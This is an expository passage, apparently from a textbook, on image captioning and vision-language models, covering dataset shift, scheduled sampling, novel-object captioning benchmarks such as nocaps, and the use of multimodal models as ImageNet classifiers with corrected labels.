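Copying should fail when the training set has nothing similar. To test this, Devlin, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Language Models for Image Captioning*, ranked about 20,000 test photographs by their average similarity to the 50 closest training photographs. They compared a version of the copier with two generators. One is a recurrent network much like Show and Tell. The other, which had scored 0.912 on the official test, first predicts which words belong in the caption. It then arranges them into hundreds of candidate sentences, crossing off each word as a sentence uses it, and another network helps choose the sentence that best matches the picture.

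The judges saw each system's caption next to a person's for 1,000 of the photographs and said which was better.

| System | Captions already in training set | Judged at least as good as a person's | BLEU, all photographs | BLEU, least familiar 20% | BLEU, most familiar 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word detector | 30.0% | 34.0% | 25.7 | 20.9 | 29.9 |
| Recurrent network | 60.3% | 29.0% | 25.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 |
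| Copier | 100% | 27.6% | 26.0 | 18.4 | 33.2 |

The copier had the highest BLEU score on familiar photographs and the lowest on unfamiliar ones. The judges preferred both generators to the copier, although its overall BLEU score was slightly higher than theirs.

The advantage of generating captions comes almost entirely from the word detector. The ability to write new sentences was not enough to describe new scenes well. The recurrent network beat the copier by only 0.4 BLEU points on unfamiliar photographs and by 1.4 percentage points with the judges, a gap too small to confirm with 1,000 photographs. Its captions were also less varied, with 33.1% unique within the test set, compared with 36.6% of the copier's.

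Even the least familiar photographs here came from COCO, whose builders searched for the same 80 object categories throughout. Devlin and colleagues recommended collecting test photographs with different search queries, so that the test and training distributions would differ.

### Moving a captioner to another dataset

Testing a captioner on another dataset can change both the photographs and the labelling convention. Vinyals and colleagues first tried Flickr8k and Flickr30k, which the same group had collected using the same convention. Training on Flickr30k, the larger of the two, raised the BLEU score on Flickr8k by 4 points. COCO is larger still, but its makers had collected it differently, and training on it instead lowered the scores on the Flickr photographs by 10 points.

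The drop in score was larger on SBU, a collection of a million Flickr photographs captioned by the people who uploaded them. Those people might mention where a photograph was taken, which COCO's caption writers could not know. Show and Tell's BLEU-1 score on SBU was 28 after training on SBU's captions but only 16 after training on COCO's, even though COCO's captions are less noisy.

More recent captioners still do worse with captions from a different dataset. The system in *MeaCap* (2024), which consults a memory of stored captions, had a CIDEr score of 0.594 on Flickr30k with Flickr30k captions and 0.439 with COCO captions. On COCO, its score fell from 0.954 with COCO captions to 0.564 with Flickr30k captions.

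These drops probably exaggerate how much worse the descriptions are. BLEU and CIDEr compare each caption with sentences written to the new dataset's convention, so an accurate caption in COCO's style loses points for its wording. Vinyals and colleagues considered their captioner's descriptions of the Flickr photographs still reasonable. They also had people rate captions from a COCO-trained version on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.72 for COCO photographs and 2.45 for photographs from Pascal, a dataset with no training captions of its own. Human-written captions for Flickr8k averaged 3.89 on the same scale.

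### Training on people's words, writing from its own

A captioner also faces a distribution shift within each caption. During training, it always reads a human annotator's words, but when it captions a new photograph, it reads its own. Suppose it mistakes a giraffe for a zebra and starts with "a zebra with a". The picture shows a long neck, but the training captions contain few zebras with long necks, so the next prediction is less reliable too. Bengio and colleagues warned that early mistakes could grow quickly in this way. Researchers call the problem exposure bias.

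Their remedy, scheduled sampling, gives the captioner practice with its own words. Before each prediction in training, the algorithm flips a weighted coin. With probability ε it feeds in the annotator's previous word, and otherwise it feeds in a word that the captioner has predicted. The captioner's early predictions are nearly random, so ε starts close to 1 and falls as training goes on. At step i, it is

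ε = k / (k + exp(i/k)),

where the engineer picks k. If k is 1,000, ε starts at 0.999 and reaches 0.5 after about 6,900 steps.

Scheduled sampling raised CIDEr on COCO from 0.895 to 0.921 and BLEU-4 from 28.8 to 30.6, and the team used it in its winning entry to the 2015 contest. Always feeding in the captioner's own words during training reduced CIDEr to 0.497. Replacing annotators' words with random words from the dictionary gave 0.909, so about half of the gain in CIDEr didn't depend on training the captioner with its own words.

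Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling rewards the wrong predictions. For a picture of a red bus and a blue train, half the annotators might write "red bus" and half "blue train". When the annotator's caption is "red bus", scheduled sampling may replace "red" with the captioner's own first word, "blue". The target for the second word is still "bus", so training rewards the false caption "blue bus".

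With ordinary training, the loss is lowest when "train" has a probability of 1 after "blue". With scheduled sampling, the best probability is ε + (1 − ε)/2, which is 0.75 when ε is 0.5. It falls to 0.5 as ε approaches zero, so the captioner does best by ignoring the first word. Huszár speculated that the method succeeded in the contest partly because the team stopped training before it fully converged.

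He proposed a different explanation for strange sentences. Log loss penalises a captioner heavily for giving a low probability to something people wrote, but less for giving probability to sentences nobody would write. A captioner that can't match people's captions exactly will therefore spread its probability too widely. He argued that adversarial training, of the kind Shetty and colleagues later used, corrects some of this.

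Errors may also build up less than Bengio and colleagues feared. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that text generators lost a little quality when they continued from their own text, but the loss did not grow with the length of that text. The generators often recovered from a bad start. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that the build-up seen in practice may come from training difficulties, such as the choice of network or optimisation method, rather than from predicting one word at a time.

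*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that if some setting of the network's weights would reproduce the true distribution of sentences exactly, training with log loss has an error guarantee that doesn't get worse with length. If no setting would, the quality of the generated text can decline as it gets longer. This is probably the case for real captioners, but COCO's captions average only about ten words, so errors have little chance to build up.

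## Captioning objects that the training captions never mention

Show and Tell took its vocabulary from its training captions, so it could not name an object that those captions never mentioned. The missing words were a bigger obstacle than the image encoder. ImageNet has a class for zebras, so an encoder trained on it computes features that set zebras apart, but a captioner trained on captions that never mention zebras doesn't learn to connect those features with a word. Researchers call an object novel if it appears in the test pictures but rarely or never in the training captions, even if the system has thousands of labelled pictures of it.

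To name objects missing from the training captions, early systems took the word from an image classifier or an object detector. Later systems learned such words from web text, and by 2021 one of them scored well above people on the main test of captioning novel objects.

### The held-out COCO test

In *Deep Compositional Captioning* (2015), Hendricks, Venugopalan and colleagues made eight objects novel by dropping every COCO training picture with a caption that mentioned any of them. This cut the training set from 82,783 pictures to 70,194. To choose the objects, they grouped COCO's 80 object categories by the similarity of their word vectors and took one from each group: bottle, bus, couch, microwave, pizza, racket, suitcase and zebra. The remaining captions therefore still mention something similar to each removed object, such as a giraffe for the zebra.

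In this test, a system may learn from labelled pictures of an object, such as a zebra, and from sentences about it, but not from pictures of it paired with captions.

Ordinary caption scores can miss a failure here, because a description of a boy playing tennis may score well without the word "racket". Hendricks and colleagues therefore also measured whether captions named the removed object, using the F1 score:

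F1 = 2 × correct mentions / (all mentions + all pictures that should have one).

Suppose 100 test pictures show zebras, and a captioner writes "zebra" for 60 pictures, 50 of them correctly. Its F1 score is 100/160, or 62.5%. A standard captioner scored 0 on all eight objects, and so did Hendricks and colleagues' system before they added a remedy. It described a picture of zebras as "Two giraffes are eating grass in the field."

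### Learning from separate pictures and text

The system has an image classifier, trained on labelled pictures, and a language model, trained on text to predict the next word. To write a caption, it gives each word in the dictionary one score based on the picture and another based on the words so far, adds the two, and applies softmax. It learns the weights for familiar words from captions. For "zebra", it copies the weights of the familiar word with the closest vector, "giraffe", then adjusts them so that the score depends on the classifier's output for zebras instead of giraffes. The system then uses "zebra" in captions the way it uses "giraffe", but for pictures of zebras.

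This raised the average F1 score from 0 to 39.8%, compared with 54.8% for the same system trained on captions for all eight objects. Scores for individual objects ranged from 79.9% for zebras to 4.6% for bottles. Copying works badly when two words have related meanings but different roles in a sentence. For example, the system copied the weights for "racket" from "tennis" and produced the caption "A man playing a racket on a court."

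The Novel Object Captioner, which Venugopalan, Mooney and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Captioning Images with Diverse Objects*, does not use copying. It trains a classifier on labelled pictures, a language model on text and a captioner on captioned pictures at the same time, with shared weights, and minimises the sum of their losses.

Training on all three together stops the system from forgetting. "Zebra" is in its dictionary but not in any training caption, so training on captions alone would keep lowering the word's score, just as log loss did for the empty "none of these" class. When the team trained the classifier first and then trained on captions alone, the average F1 score was 25.4%. Freezing the classifier's weights during the second stage raised it to 39.7%, and the full method reached 48.8% using labelled pictures and text from COCO. With ImageNet pictures and general web text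 instead, the full method's score fell to 36.5%.

Venugopalan and colleagues also tested the captioner on 638 ImageNet classes that COCO's captions never mention. It named 582 of them correctly at least once, but for the average class, it did so in only 24.7% of the pictures. It described a man holding a sitar as holding a baseball bat.

Another 52 objects did appear in COCO's captions, but half of them only 27 times or fewer. A captioner trained only on COCO named these objects in 2.9% of the relevant pictures, while the Novel Object Captioner named them in 35.2%. The first captioner's low rate fits Tanti and colleagues' finding that captioners seldom use a word unless it is very common in their training captions.

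### Templates with slots for objects

Another approach leaves the naming of objects to a detector. In *Neural Baby Talk*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2018) built a captioner that at each step either writes an ordinary word or leaves a slot tied to a region of the picture. It might write "A (region 2) is laying on the (region 4)", and the detector then identifies the regions as a cat and a laptop. A further step makes each name singular or plural and can make it more specific, changing "dog" to "puppy", for example. With a different detector, the same captioner can name different objects.

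On the held-out COCO test, this system had an average F1 score of 53.2%. It often left small objects out of its sentences, and its score for rackets was only 19.0%.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) objected in *Decoupled Novel Object Captioner* that many of the "novel" objects in earlier work weren't novel, because their names appeared in the text used to train the language model. For a new product, such text might not exist. In their training captions, they replaced the names of all familiar objects with the same placeholder, so the captioner learned where an object's name belongs without needing to know the name. For a picture of a dog and a cake, it might write "a (object) is looking at a (object)". It then compares its internal state at each placeholder with the features of the detected objects to select the name for each one.

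The average F1 score was 57.9%. Filling the placeholders at random from the most confidently detected objects gave 46.5%, so most of the gain came from having placeholders at all. However, Wu and colleagues trained their detector on labelled COCO pictures of all eight objects, so the system still needed labelled pictures of objects, such as zebras, that its training captions never mentioned.

### Constrained beam search

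In *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search* (2016), Anderson, Fernando and colleagues changed how a captioner searches for a caption, but not how it is built. Ordinary beam search keeps only the most probable partial captions, so a caption with an unlikely word such as "zebra" is usually dropped early. Constrained beam search takes a list of words the caption must include and keeps a separate beam for each combination of those words.

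If the required words are "zebra" and "grass", the search uses four beams, one each for partial captions that contain neither word, only "zebra", only "grass", or both. When the captioner extends "a" to "a zebra", the result moves from the first beam to the second. The search ranks it there only against other captions that contain "zebra" but not "grass", so it can keep "a zebra" even if "a giraffe" is a hundred times more probable. The search ends when a finished caption with both words is more probable than every unfinished one. The number of beams doubles with each required word, so four words need 16.

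The captioner must also be able to score words that its training captions never used. Anderson and colleagues gave every word a fixed vector learned from web text. At each step the captioner produces a vector, and a word's score is the dot product of that vector and the word's own, much as in DeViSE. To add "zebra", they only had to add its vector. This vector resembles the one for "giraffe", so the two words get similar scores at each step.

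The required words came from the image classifier that Hendricks and colleagues had trained. The table shows results on the held-out COCO test. CIDEr scores in the table and the rest of this section are multiplied by 100.

| Required words | F1, removed objects | CIDEr, pictures with removed objects | CIDEr, other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.7 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 27.2% | 68.9 | 93.4 |
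| 2 | 38.7% | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| 3 | 48.4% | 77.5 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 54.0% | 77.9 | 86.3 |
| None, but trained on all captions | 59.4% | 93.8 | 91.7 |

Forcing the classifier's words into the caption gave a higher F1 score than the 39.8% that Hendricks and colleagues got with the same classifier. But each extra required word makes a clumsy or false caption more likely. When required to use "bed", "couch", "woman" and "girl", the captioner produced "A woman and a girl couch on a bed." On pictures of familiar objects, requiring four words lowered the CIDEr score by nearly seven points.

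Constrained beam search works with many kinds of captioning system. When Lu and colleagues added it to Neural Baby Talk and required each caption to mention two detected objects, the average F1 score rose to 70.3%, mainly because the captions included small objects. The score for rackets rose from 19.8% with one required object to 74.8% with two.

### nocaps

Eight objects chosen for their similarity to familiar ones make a small and rather easy test. Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018) built a much larger one, *nocaps*, from Open Images, a collection of photographs with labelled boxes around objects from 600 classes. *nocaps* has 15,100 images, 4,500 for validation and 10,600 for testing. Nearly 400 of its object classes appear rarely or never in COCO's captions. The team left out images with only one class of object and favoured those with many, so the average image shows four classes,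 compared with 2.9 in COCO.

Paid workers wrote 11 captions for each picture, 166,100 in all. Ten serve as references, and the eleventh, chosen at random, is used to measure how well a person scores. The instructions were close to COCO's, except that the interface listed the names of the objects in the picture, which workers did not have to use. The list was added because workers in a pilot study did not always recognise unusual objects, and one called a red panda a "brown rodent".

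The rules allow captions only from COCO's training set, but systems may also train on 1.7 million Open Images pictures with labels and boxes. Agrawal and colleagues wanted to separate recognising an object from describing it. They gave systems trained on other captions their own leaderboard.

They sorted the classes by how familiar COCO makes them. The familiar ones are COCO's 80 categories and 39 others that its training captions mention more than 1,000 times, such as "table" and "tree". This divides the test pictures into three subsets:

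- **In-domain:** 1,311 pictures with only familiar classes.
- **Near-domain:** 7,406 pictures with both familiar and novel classes.
- **Out-of-domain:** 1,883 pictures with only novel classes.

The table gives CIDEr scores on the test pictures. UpDown was a strong captioner of the time, and COCO was its only source of captions.

| System | In-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
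| UpDown | 74.3 | 56.9 | 30.1 | 54.3 |
| UpDown with constrained beam search | 76.0 | 74.2 | 66.7 | 73.1 |
| Neural Baby Talk | 60.9 | 53.2 | 48.7 | 53.4 |
| Neural Baby Talk with constrained beam search | 63.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| People | 80.6 | 84.6 | 91.6 | 85.3 |

UpDown's score on novel objects was less than half its score on familiar ones. Requiring its captions to mention up to three detected objects raised the novel-object score from 30.1 to 66.7, though this version also used word vectors from a language model trained on other text. People scored highest on the novel objects, perhaps because the list of object names led them to use the same rare words, which CIDEr weights more heavily.

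UpDown often misidentified novel objects as familiar ones with a similar shape. It described a man with a rifle as "A man in a red shirt holding a baseball bat", and a dolphin's fin as a bird. With constrained beam search, the first caption became "A man in a red hat holding a baseball rifle." The search inserted the right noun, but the captioner still produced "baseball" after "holding a".

Better detection would remove only some of these errors. When Agrawal and colleagues supplied the correct object labels for the validation pictures, the score on novel objects rose from 71.7 to 86.7, but people scored 95.7. Even then, the system still called the rifle a "baseball rifle" and captioned the dolphin picture "A whale dolphin swimming in the ocean on the ocean."

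The method also made captions of COCO's own pictures worse, lowering UpDown's CIDEr score from 116.2 to 95.4, almost entirely because of the forced words. Part of the reason is probably that a detector doesn't indicate which objects are important, whereas COCO's annotators were told to leave out unimportant details. Detectors also make mistakes. Constrained beam search added "kites" to a nocaps caption of a beach with chairs and umbrellas, and the word disappeared when the team supplied the correct labels.

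### Passing the human score

A Microsoft system passed the overall human score on nocaps without using any captions beyond COCO's. In *VIVO* (2020), Hu, Yin and colleagues trained a network on Open Images pictures tagged with 6,400 different object names, with no sentences. At each training step, they hid some of a picture's tags and had the network predict them from the picture and the remaining tags. This taught it to link the word "accordion" with how an accordion looks.

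The team then trained the same network on COCO's captions, together with tags from a detector. From a caption such as "a person holding a dog", the network learns how to combine two tags in a sentence, and it can then write "a person holding an accordion". VIVO scored 86.6 on the nocaps test pictures, compared with 85.3 for people, but on the out-of-domain pictures it scored 80.1, compared with 91.6 for people.

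Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021) dropped the restriction on captions in *SimVLM*. They trained a captioner on pictures from the web and the text that web pages attach to them. The captioner received a picture, sometimes with the beginning of its text, and predicted the text that followed word by word. Training lasted about a million steps, with 4,096 image-text pairs in each. The table compares the largest version, after further training on COCO's captions, with VIVO and with people at captioning the nocaps validation pictures.

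| System | In-domain | Near-domain | Out-of-domain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIVO | 92.2 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| SimVLM | 113.7 | 110.9 | 115.2 | 112.2 |
| People | 84.4 | 85.0 | 95.7 | 87.1 |

SimVLM no longer did worse on novel objects than on familiar ones. It also needed few of COCO's captions, scoring 110.4 overall with 1% of them.

Without training on any of COCO's captions, SimVLM scored 101.4 on nocaps but only 32.2 on COCO. The gap is puzzling because the workers for both collections followed similar instructions. CIDEr scores from different datasets are not directly comparable, but this alone seems unlikely to explain a threefold difference. SimVLM's score after training on 1% of the captions is therefore better evidence of how little COCO-style training it needed.

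### Whether the objects are still novel

SimVLM's web text almost certainly mentions dolphins, rifles and most of the other objects in nocaps. Like CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, its score of 115.2 is therefore weak evidence about objects absent from its training data. SimVLM scores nearly the same on the objects nocaps classes as familiar and those it classes as novel, as one would expect if its training data included both.

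The objects were not entirely new to VIVO either. *NOC-REK* (2022), which introduced a captioner that looks up object names in an outside vocabulary, attributes VIVO's strong results to pretraining that covered all the objects in nocaps. The rules allowed this, because nocaps tests whether a system can use a word in a sentence after learning it from labels. VIVO did so less often than its CIDEr score suggests, with an F1 score for naming objects of 46.3% for familiar classes and 30.6% for novel ones.

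Few of the objects in nocaps are absent from COCO's pictures. Hu and colleagues ran a detector with 568 classes on both collections. It never found 194 of the classes in COCO's training pictures, but these made up only 0.24% of the objects it found in the nocaps validation pictures. Classes that it found in COCO at most 100 times, including those 194, made up 16%. Most novel objects in nocaps therefore do appear in COCO's pictures, though rarely, but COCO's captions don't mention them.

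nocaps can still test novelty if researchers keep to its original restriction. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) does so by comparing only captioners trained on COCO's captions. For a system trained on web text, a fair test would need objects that its training text doesn't mention, and those are much harder to find.

### What a higher CIDEr score means

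A captioner can beat people on CIDEr without describing pictures better. Suppose that 70% of people would call the animal in a photograph a dolphin and 30% would call it a porpoise. A captioner that always writes "dolphin" agrees with 70% of the reference captions. A randomly chosen person has a 70% chance of writing "dolphin" and a 30% chance of writing "porpoise", and so agrees with 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, on average. The captioner scores higher because it always uses the majority's word, whether or not the majority is right.

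Show and Tell had already outscored people on COCO in 2015, and UpDown's score of 116.2 on that benchmark is far above the human score of 85.4.

VIVO had a further advantage because the final stage of its training directly rewarded high CIDEr scores. Without that stage, it scored 85.3 on the validation pictures, below people's 87.1. VIVO also scored lower than people on the test pictures, by 12.4 to 14.6, when captions were measured with SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relationships they mention and depends less on exact wording.

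The case for SimVLM is stronger. Wang and colleagues did not train it to raise its CIDEr score, and the people it beat had the advantage of seeing the objects' names. Its SPICE score on nocaps was 14.5, while people scored 14.2 on the validation pictures and 14.6 on the test pictures. By that measure, SimVLM's captions contained about as much correct information as people's, so much of its 25-point lead on CIDEr probably came from choosing more typical words.

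## Vision-language models that answer in free text

Most captioners take only a picture as input, so they write the same kind of sentence whatever the user wants to know. A vision-language model also takes text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes an answer. A class label, a yes or no, a caption and the position of a bounding box can all be written as text, so one model can classify images, caption them and detect objects. But the length and style of its answers still depend on the examples it learned from.

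### How a language model reads a picture

Show and Tell turned a photograph into one vector and gave it to the captioner as if it were a word. Vision-language models do the same with hundreds of vectors. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Google's Gemma 3. Its image encoder divides a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. The model then averages neighbouring vectors in groups of 16, which leaves 256, and a learned matrix converts each of these to the length of the language model's word vectors. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL instead uses a small network to merge each block of four neighbouring vectors into one, and a larger picture produces more vectors.

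The language model is a network already trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token. It turns the question's tokens into vectors, which join the image vectors in one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that an earlier Qwen model treats the image vectors in this sequence like the vectors of any other tokens. To predict each token of the answer, the language model uses attention, which gives every earlier vector a weight and combines the vectors by those weights. Any word of the answer can therefore depend on any part of the picture and any word of the question.

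A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time, as a captioner does. Its vocabulary is still finite, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes, but it includes pieces of words. The model can therefore spell out a name that none of its training captions contain, which Show and Tell could not do because its dictionary held only whole words.

*Hawkeye* (2026) describes the standard training recipe as next-token prediction on images paired with text, combined with instruction tuning, in which each example pairs a question or request with a suitable answer. The loss is again a sum of log losses, so the model learns which answers usually follow which requests.

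### Boxes, lists and yes/no answers as text

*CoME-VL* (2026) writes a box as text using six tokens: an opening marker, four coordinates and a closing marker. It divides the picture's width and height into 1,000 equal bins each, and each coordinate is a bin number. Suppose a giraffe fills the box from (200, 60) to (440, 570) in a picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high. As fractions of the width and height, the coordinates are 0.25, 0.10, 0.55 and 0.95, so the tokens are 250, 100, 550 and 950. As with a caption, the probability of the box is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

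Ordinary log loss ignores the distance between bins. If the correct left edge is bin 250, the loss penalises bin 251 as much as bin 900, although bin 251 is less than a pixel away. The model has to learn from examples that neighbouring bins mean nearly the same thing.

Text is an awkward format for some outputs. Marking every pixel of an object would take a very long string, so the system in the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) extends its output beyond text. It uses a special token to mark where an outline belongs, and a separate part of the system draws the outline from the language model's internal state at that token.

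In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) broke visual tasks into simple questions to test models that could answer only in text. Many of the models failed when asked directly for the coordinates of a box around an object. To find a sheep, the researchers instead divided the picture into a grid of nine cells, asked which cells contained part of the sheep, discarded the others and repeated the process on what was left. For depth, they asked which of two regions was closer to the camera and combined many such answers into a ranking. GPT-4o and the other models of the time did worse than specialised systems on every task, and were weaker at judging three-dimensional shape than at naming objects.

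The form of the question also affects the answer. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, had Qwen3-VL find COCO's 80 object categories in photographs. When they asked only what was in a picture, it gave names outside the list, such as "van" and "banner", which were reasonable but useless for this purpose. When the question included the list, it found 93.8% of the objects in the average category, but only 67.6% of its answers were correct. With a separate yes/no question for each category, it found slightly fewer objects (90.3%), but more of its answers were correct (77.1%).

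Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which the model writes its answer. In a list, each name depends on the names before it, so the model may add a bus to a street scene because buses often appear alongside cars and traffic lights in text. When the model answers a yes/no question, it has no list to continue.

### Terse answers and the LLaVA-1.5 fix

One test photograph shows a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving car. When InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, was asked whether this was unusual and told to explain in detail, it answered only "yes". Its tuning data included many question-answering datasets in which the correct answer is a word or two.

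Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest two causes in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The questions in those datasets did not indicate that the answer should be short, so InstructBLIP could not learn when to be brief. Its instruction tuning also adjusted only the module between the image encoder and the language model, which may have been too small to control answer length.

An earlier model, LLaVA, had the opposite problem. It was good at conversation but did badly on tests that required one-word answers. It also tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, because its tuning data lacked such questions. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) counts LLaVA among the first models to apply instruction tuning to pictures. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the tuning data from COCO's captions and object boxes, producing about 158,000 conversations, detailed descriptions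 and reasoning exercises. LLaVA and InstructBLIP had the same output type, and much of the difference in their answers came from the labelling conventions of their tuning data.

For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues combined both kinds of data and added a request for "a single word or phrase" to each short-answer question. This helps the model match its answer length to what the user wants. If half the training answers to similar questions are one word long and the other half are paragraphs, a model without such a request minimizes log loss by giving a one-word answer a probability of 0.5, whatever the user wants. If the request comes before every short answer and no long one, the best probability is 1 with the request and 0 without it.

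The final tuning data included several output formats, each with its own instruction.

| Output | Instruction added | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation about a picture | None | 158,000 |
| Conversation without a picture | None | 40,000 |
| Word or phrase | Use a single word or phrase | 244,000 |
| Letter of an option | Give the letter of the right choice | 66,000 |
| Caption | Write one sentence | 22,000 |
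| Description or box for a region | Describe the region, or give its coordinates | 134,000 |

Liu and colleagues tested the changes one at a time. Adding a short-answer dataset raised LLaVA's score on MME, a test of yes/no questions, from 809.6 to 1,197.0, and the added sentence raised it to 1,323.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from the data. On MM-Vet, which tests open conversation, the score rose from 25.5 to 27.7 with the dataset, then fell to 26.3 with the sentence. The evidence that LLaVA-1.5 avoids terse answers comes mainly from examples, such as the paragraph it wrote about the man ironing.

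LLaVA-1.5 could also follow some format instructions that were not in its tuning data. One test includes questions that can't be answered from the picture. When Liu and colleagues told the model to reply "Unanswerable" to such questions, it did so for 67.8% of them, up from 11.1% without the instruction. An ImageNet classifier with an empty "none of these" class can't do this, but LLaVA-1.5 had learned the word and how to follow instructions from other text. The figure covers only the unanswerable questions, so a model that replied "Unanswerable" to every question would score 100%.

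The model also answered questions in Chinese, although all its training instructions about pictures were in English. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the 40,000 text-only conversations in the training data, some of which were in other languages.

Detailed training answers can also lead a model to make things up. Some of LLaVA's training descriptions mention things too small for its image encoder to detect. Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained on enough such descriptions learns to write details it can't detect. When they increased the resolution of the input images, LLaVA made up details much less often.

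*Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) describes rewriting the 158,000 picture conversations, about a quarter of the visual examples, to match the language model's own writing style.

### Three ways to ask an ImageNet question

A vision-language model can name an object in any words, but ImageNet classification allows only 1,000 labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel et al.) compares three ways of getting a label from such a model.

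In free naming, the model gets no list of class names. It is prompted for the most specific name for the main object and given a few examples, such as "golden retriever puppy". A text encoder then turns the answer into a vector, which is matched to the closest class name, much as DeViSE did with its image vectors. For the same GPT-4o answers, the score ranged from 63.9% to 70.9% depending on the text encoder and the wording of the class names.

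In multiple choice, the model picks one of four class names. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o chose the official label 99.6% of the time when the other three names were random. Its accuracy fell to 90.7% when the other three were classes that EVA-02, a strong ImageNet classifier, often confuses with the official one. It scored only 74.7% on the same images when it had to choose from all 1,000 names.

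When given the full list, the models sometimes answered with a name that wasn't on it, despite clear instructions. Earlier studies had counted such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues also tried mapping them to the closest listed name, as in free naming. The table shows accuracy on the official labels for the 31,250 images in the main study.

| Model | Free naming | Full list | Full list, with mapping | Answers outside the list |
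|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 10.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 59.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 0.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 26.8% |

Giving the models the list helped GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 but hurt the other two. LLaVA-OneVision gained the most from mapping because it most often gave answers that weren't on the list.

An answer outside the list is also weak evidence that the picture shows an unlisted object. GPT-4o gave such answers for 16.4% of the images that showed none of the 1,000 classes, about three times its overall rate. But those images accounted for only 220 of its 1,647 outside answers. The other 1,427 were for images that did show a listed class, and mapping produced a correct label for 334 of them (23%).

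The researchers sent pictures to GPT-4o ten at a time. When all ten came from one class, GPT-4o often gave them all the same label. This raised its accuracy from 75.8% to 86.0%, so the researchers mixed the classes in the main tests.

### Scores on corrected labels

The 31,250 images are the validation photographs from 625 classes. Kisel and colleagues left out most wild animals, which are hard for non-experts to identify. Trained annotators labeled every listed object in the remaining images. They found one valid label for 57.8% of the images, several for 37.9% and none for 4.3%. For 1,894 images, the only valid label differed from the official one.

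The table shows each system's accuracy on the old labels, on the new ones, and on those 1,894 images. SigLIP 2 compares images with class names, as CLIP does, while EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02 were trained on ImageNet's labels. For GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, the table uses the question format that worked better for each model, excluding multiple choice.

| System | Old labels | New labels | New label contradicts old |
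|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2% | 88.9% | 27.2% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |

The correction reduced EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.6. Part of this change comes from the scoring rule, which counted any answer as correct for the 1,345 images with no valid label. This rule helps a system more if it rarely matched the old labels on those images. Without those images, GPT-4o scores 81.6% on the new labels and EVA-02 scores 89.6%, a lead of about 8 points. Volkov and colleagues left such images out when they relabelled the whole validation set, and GPT-5.4 still gained 5 points.

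### Whether EVA-02 learned ImageNet's mistakes

The 1,894 images are those on which the old and new labels disagree, so any system that usually matches the old labels will do badly on them. EVA-02's low score there therefore doesn't by itself show that it learned ImageNet's labelling convention. The relevant measure is how often it repeats a label that the annotators rejected.

The study's annotators replaced the official label on 2,972 images, including some with several valid labels. EVA-02 gave the rejected label on about 61% of these images and GPT-4o on about 38%. EVA-02 did not train on the validation labels, but its training labels came from much the same process. GPT-4o's rate shows that many of the rejected labels are easy mistakes to make. A more accurate classifier should make fewer of them, so EVA-02's higher rate suggests that it learned some of them from the training set.

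A comparison of two systems built on DINOv3, a family of image encoders trained without labels, supports the same conclusion. One finds the 11 ImageNet training images most similar to a new picture and uses their labels. It scored 27.1% on the 1,894 images, almost the same as EVA-02. The other compares the picture with class names and scored 36.0%, although it uses a smaller encoder and was less accurate on the old labels overall. Using ImageNet's labels seems to be enough to reproduce the pattern, even when the encoder wasn't trained on them.

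However, the new labels are not reliable enough to support this argument. On about half of the 1,894 images, GPT-4o gave a listed name that disagreed with the new label. Annotators reviewed these images again with suggestions from GPT-4o, SigLIP 2 and both sets of labels, without being told which source each suggestion came from. They judged the new label completely wrong in 50.6% of these images and accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or with another label, in 52.6%. These second corrections can't settle the comparison with EVA-02, because the annotators saw GPT-4o's answers but not EVA-02's.

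GPT-4o had no clear preference for the new labels either. In a multiple-choice test that offered both the old and new labels, it chose the new one for 52% of the images where the two conflicted. The sample included only 36 such images, but the result suggests that many of the disputed images are ambiguous.

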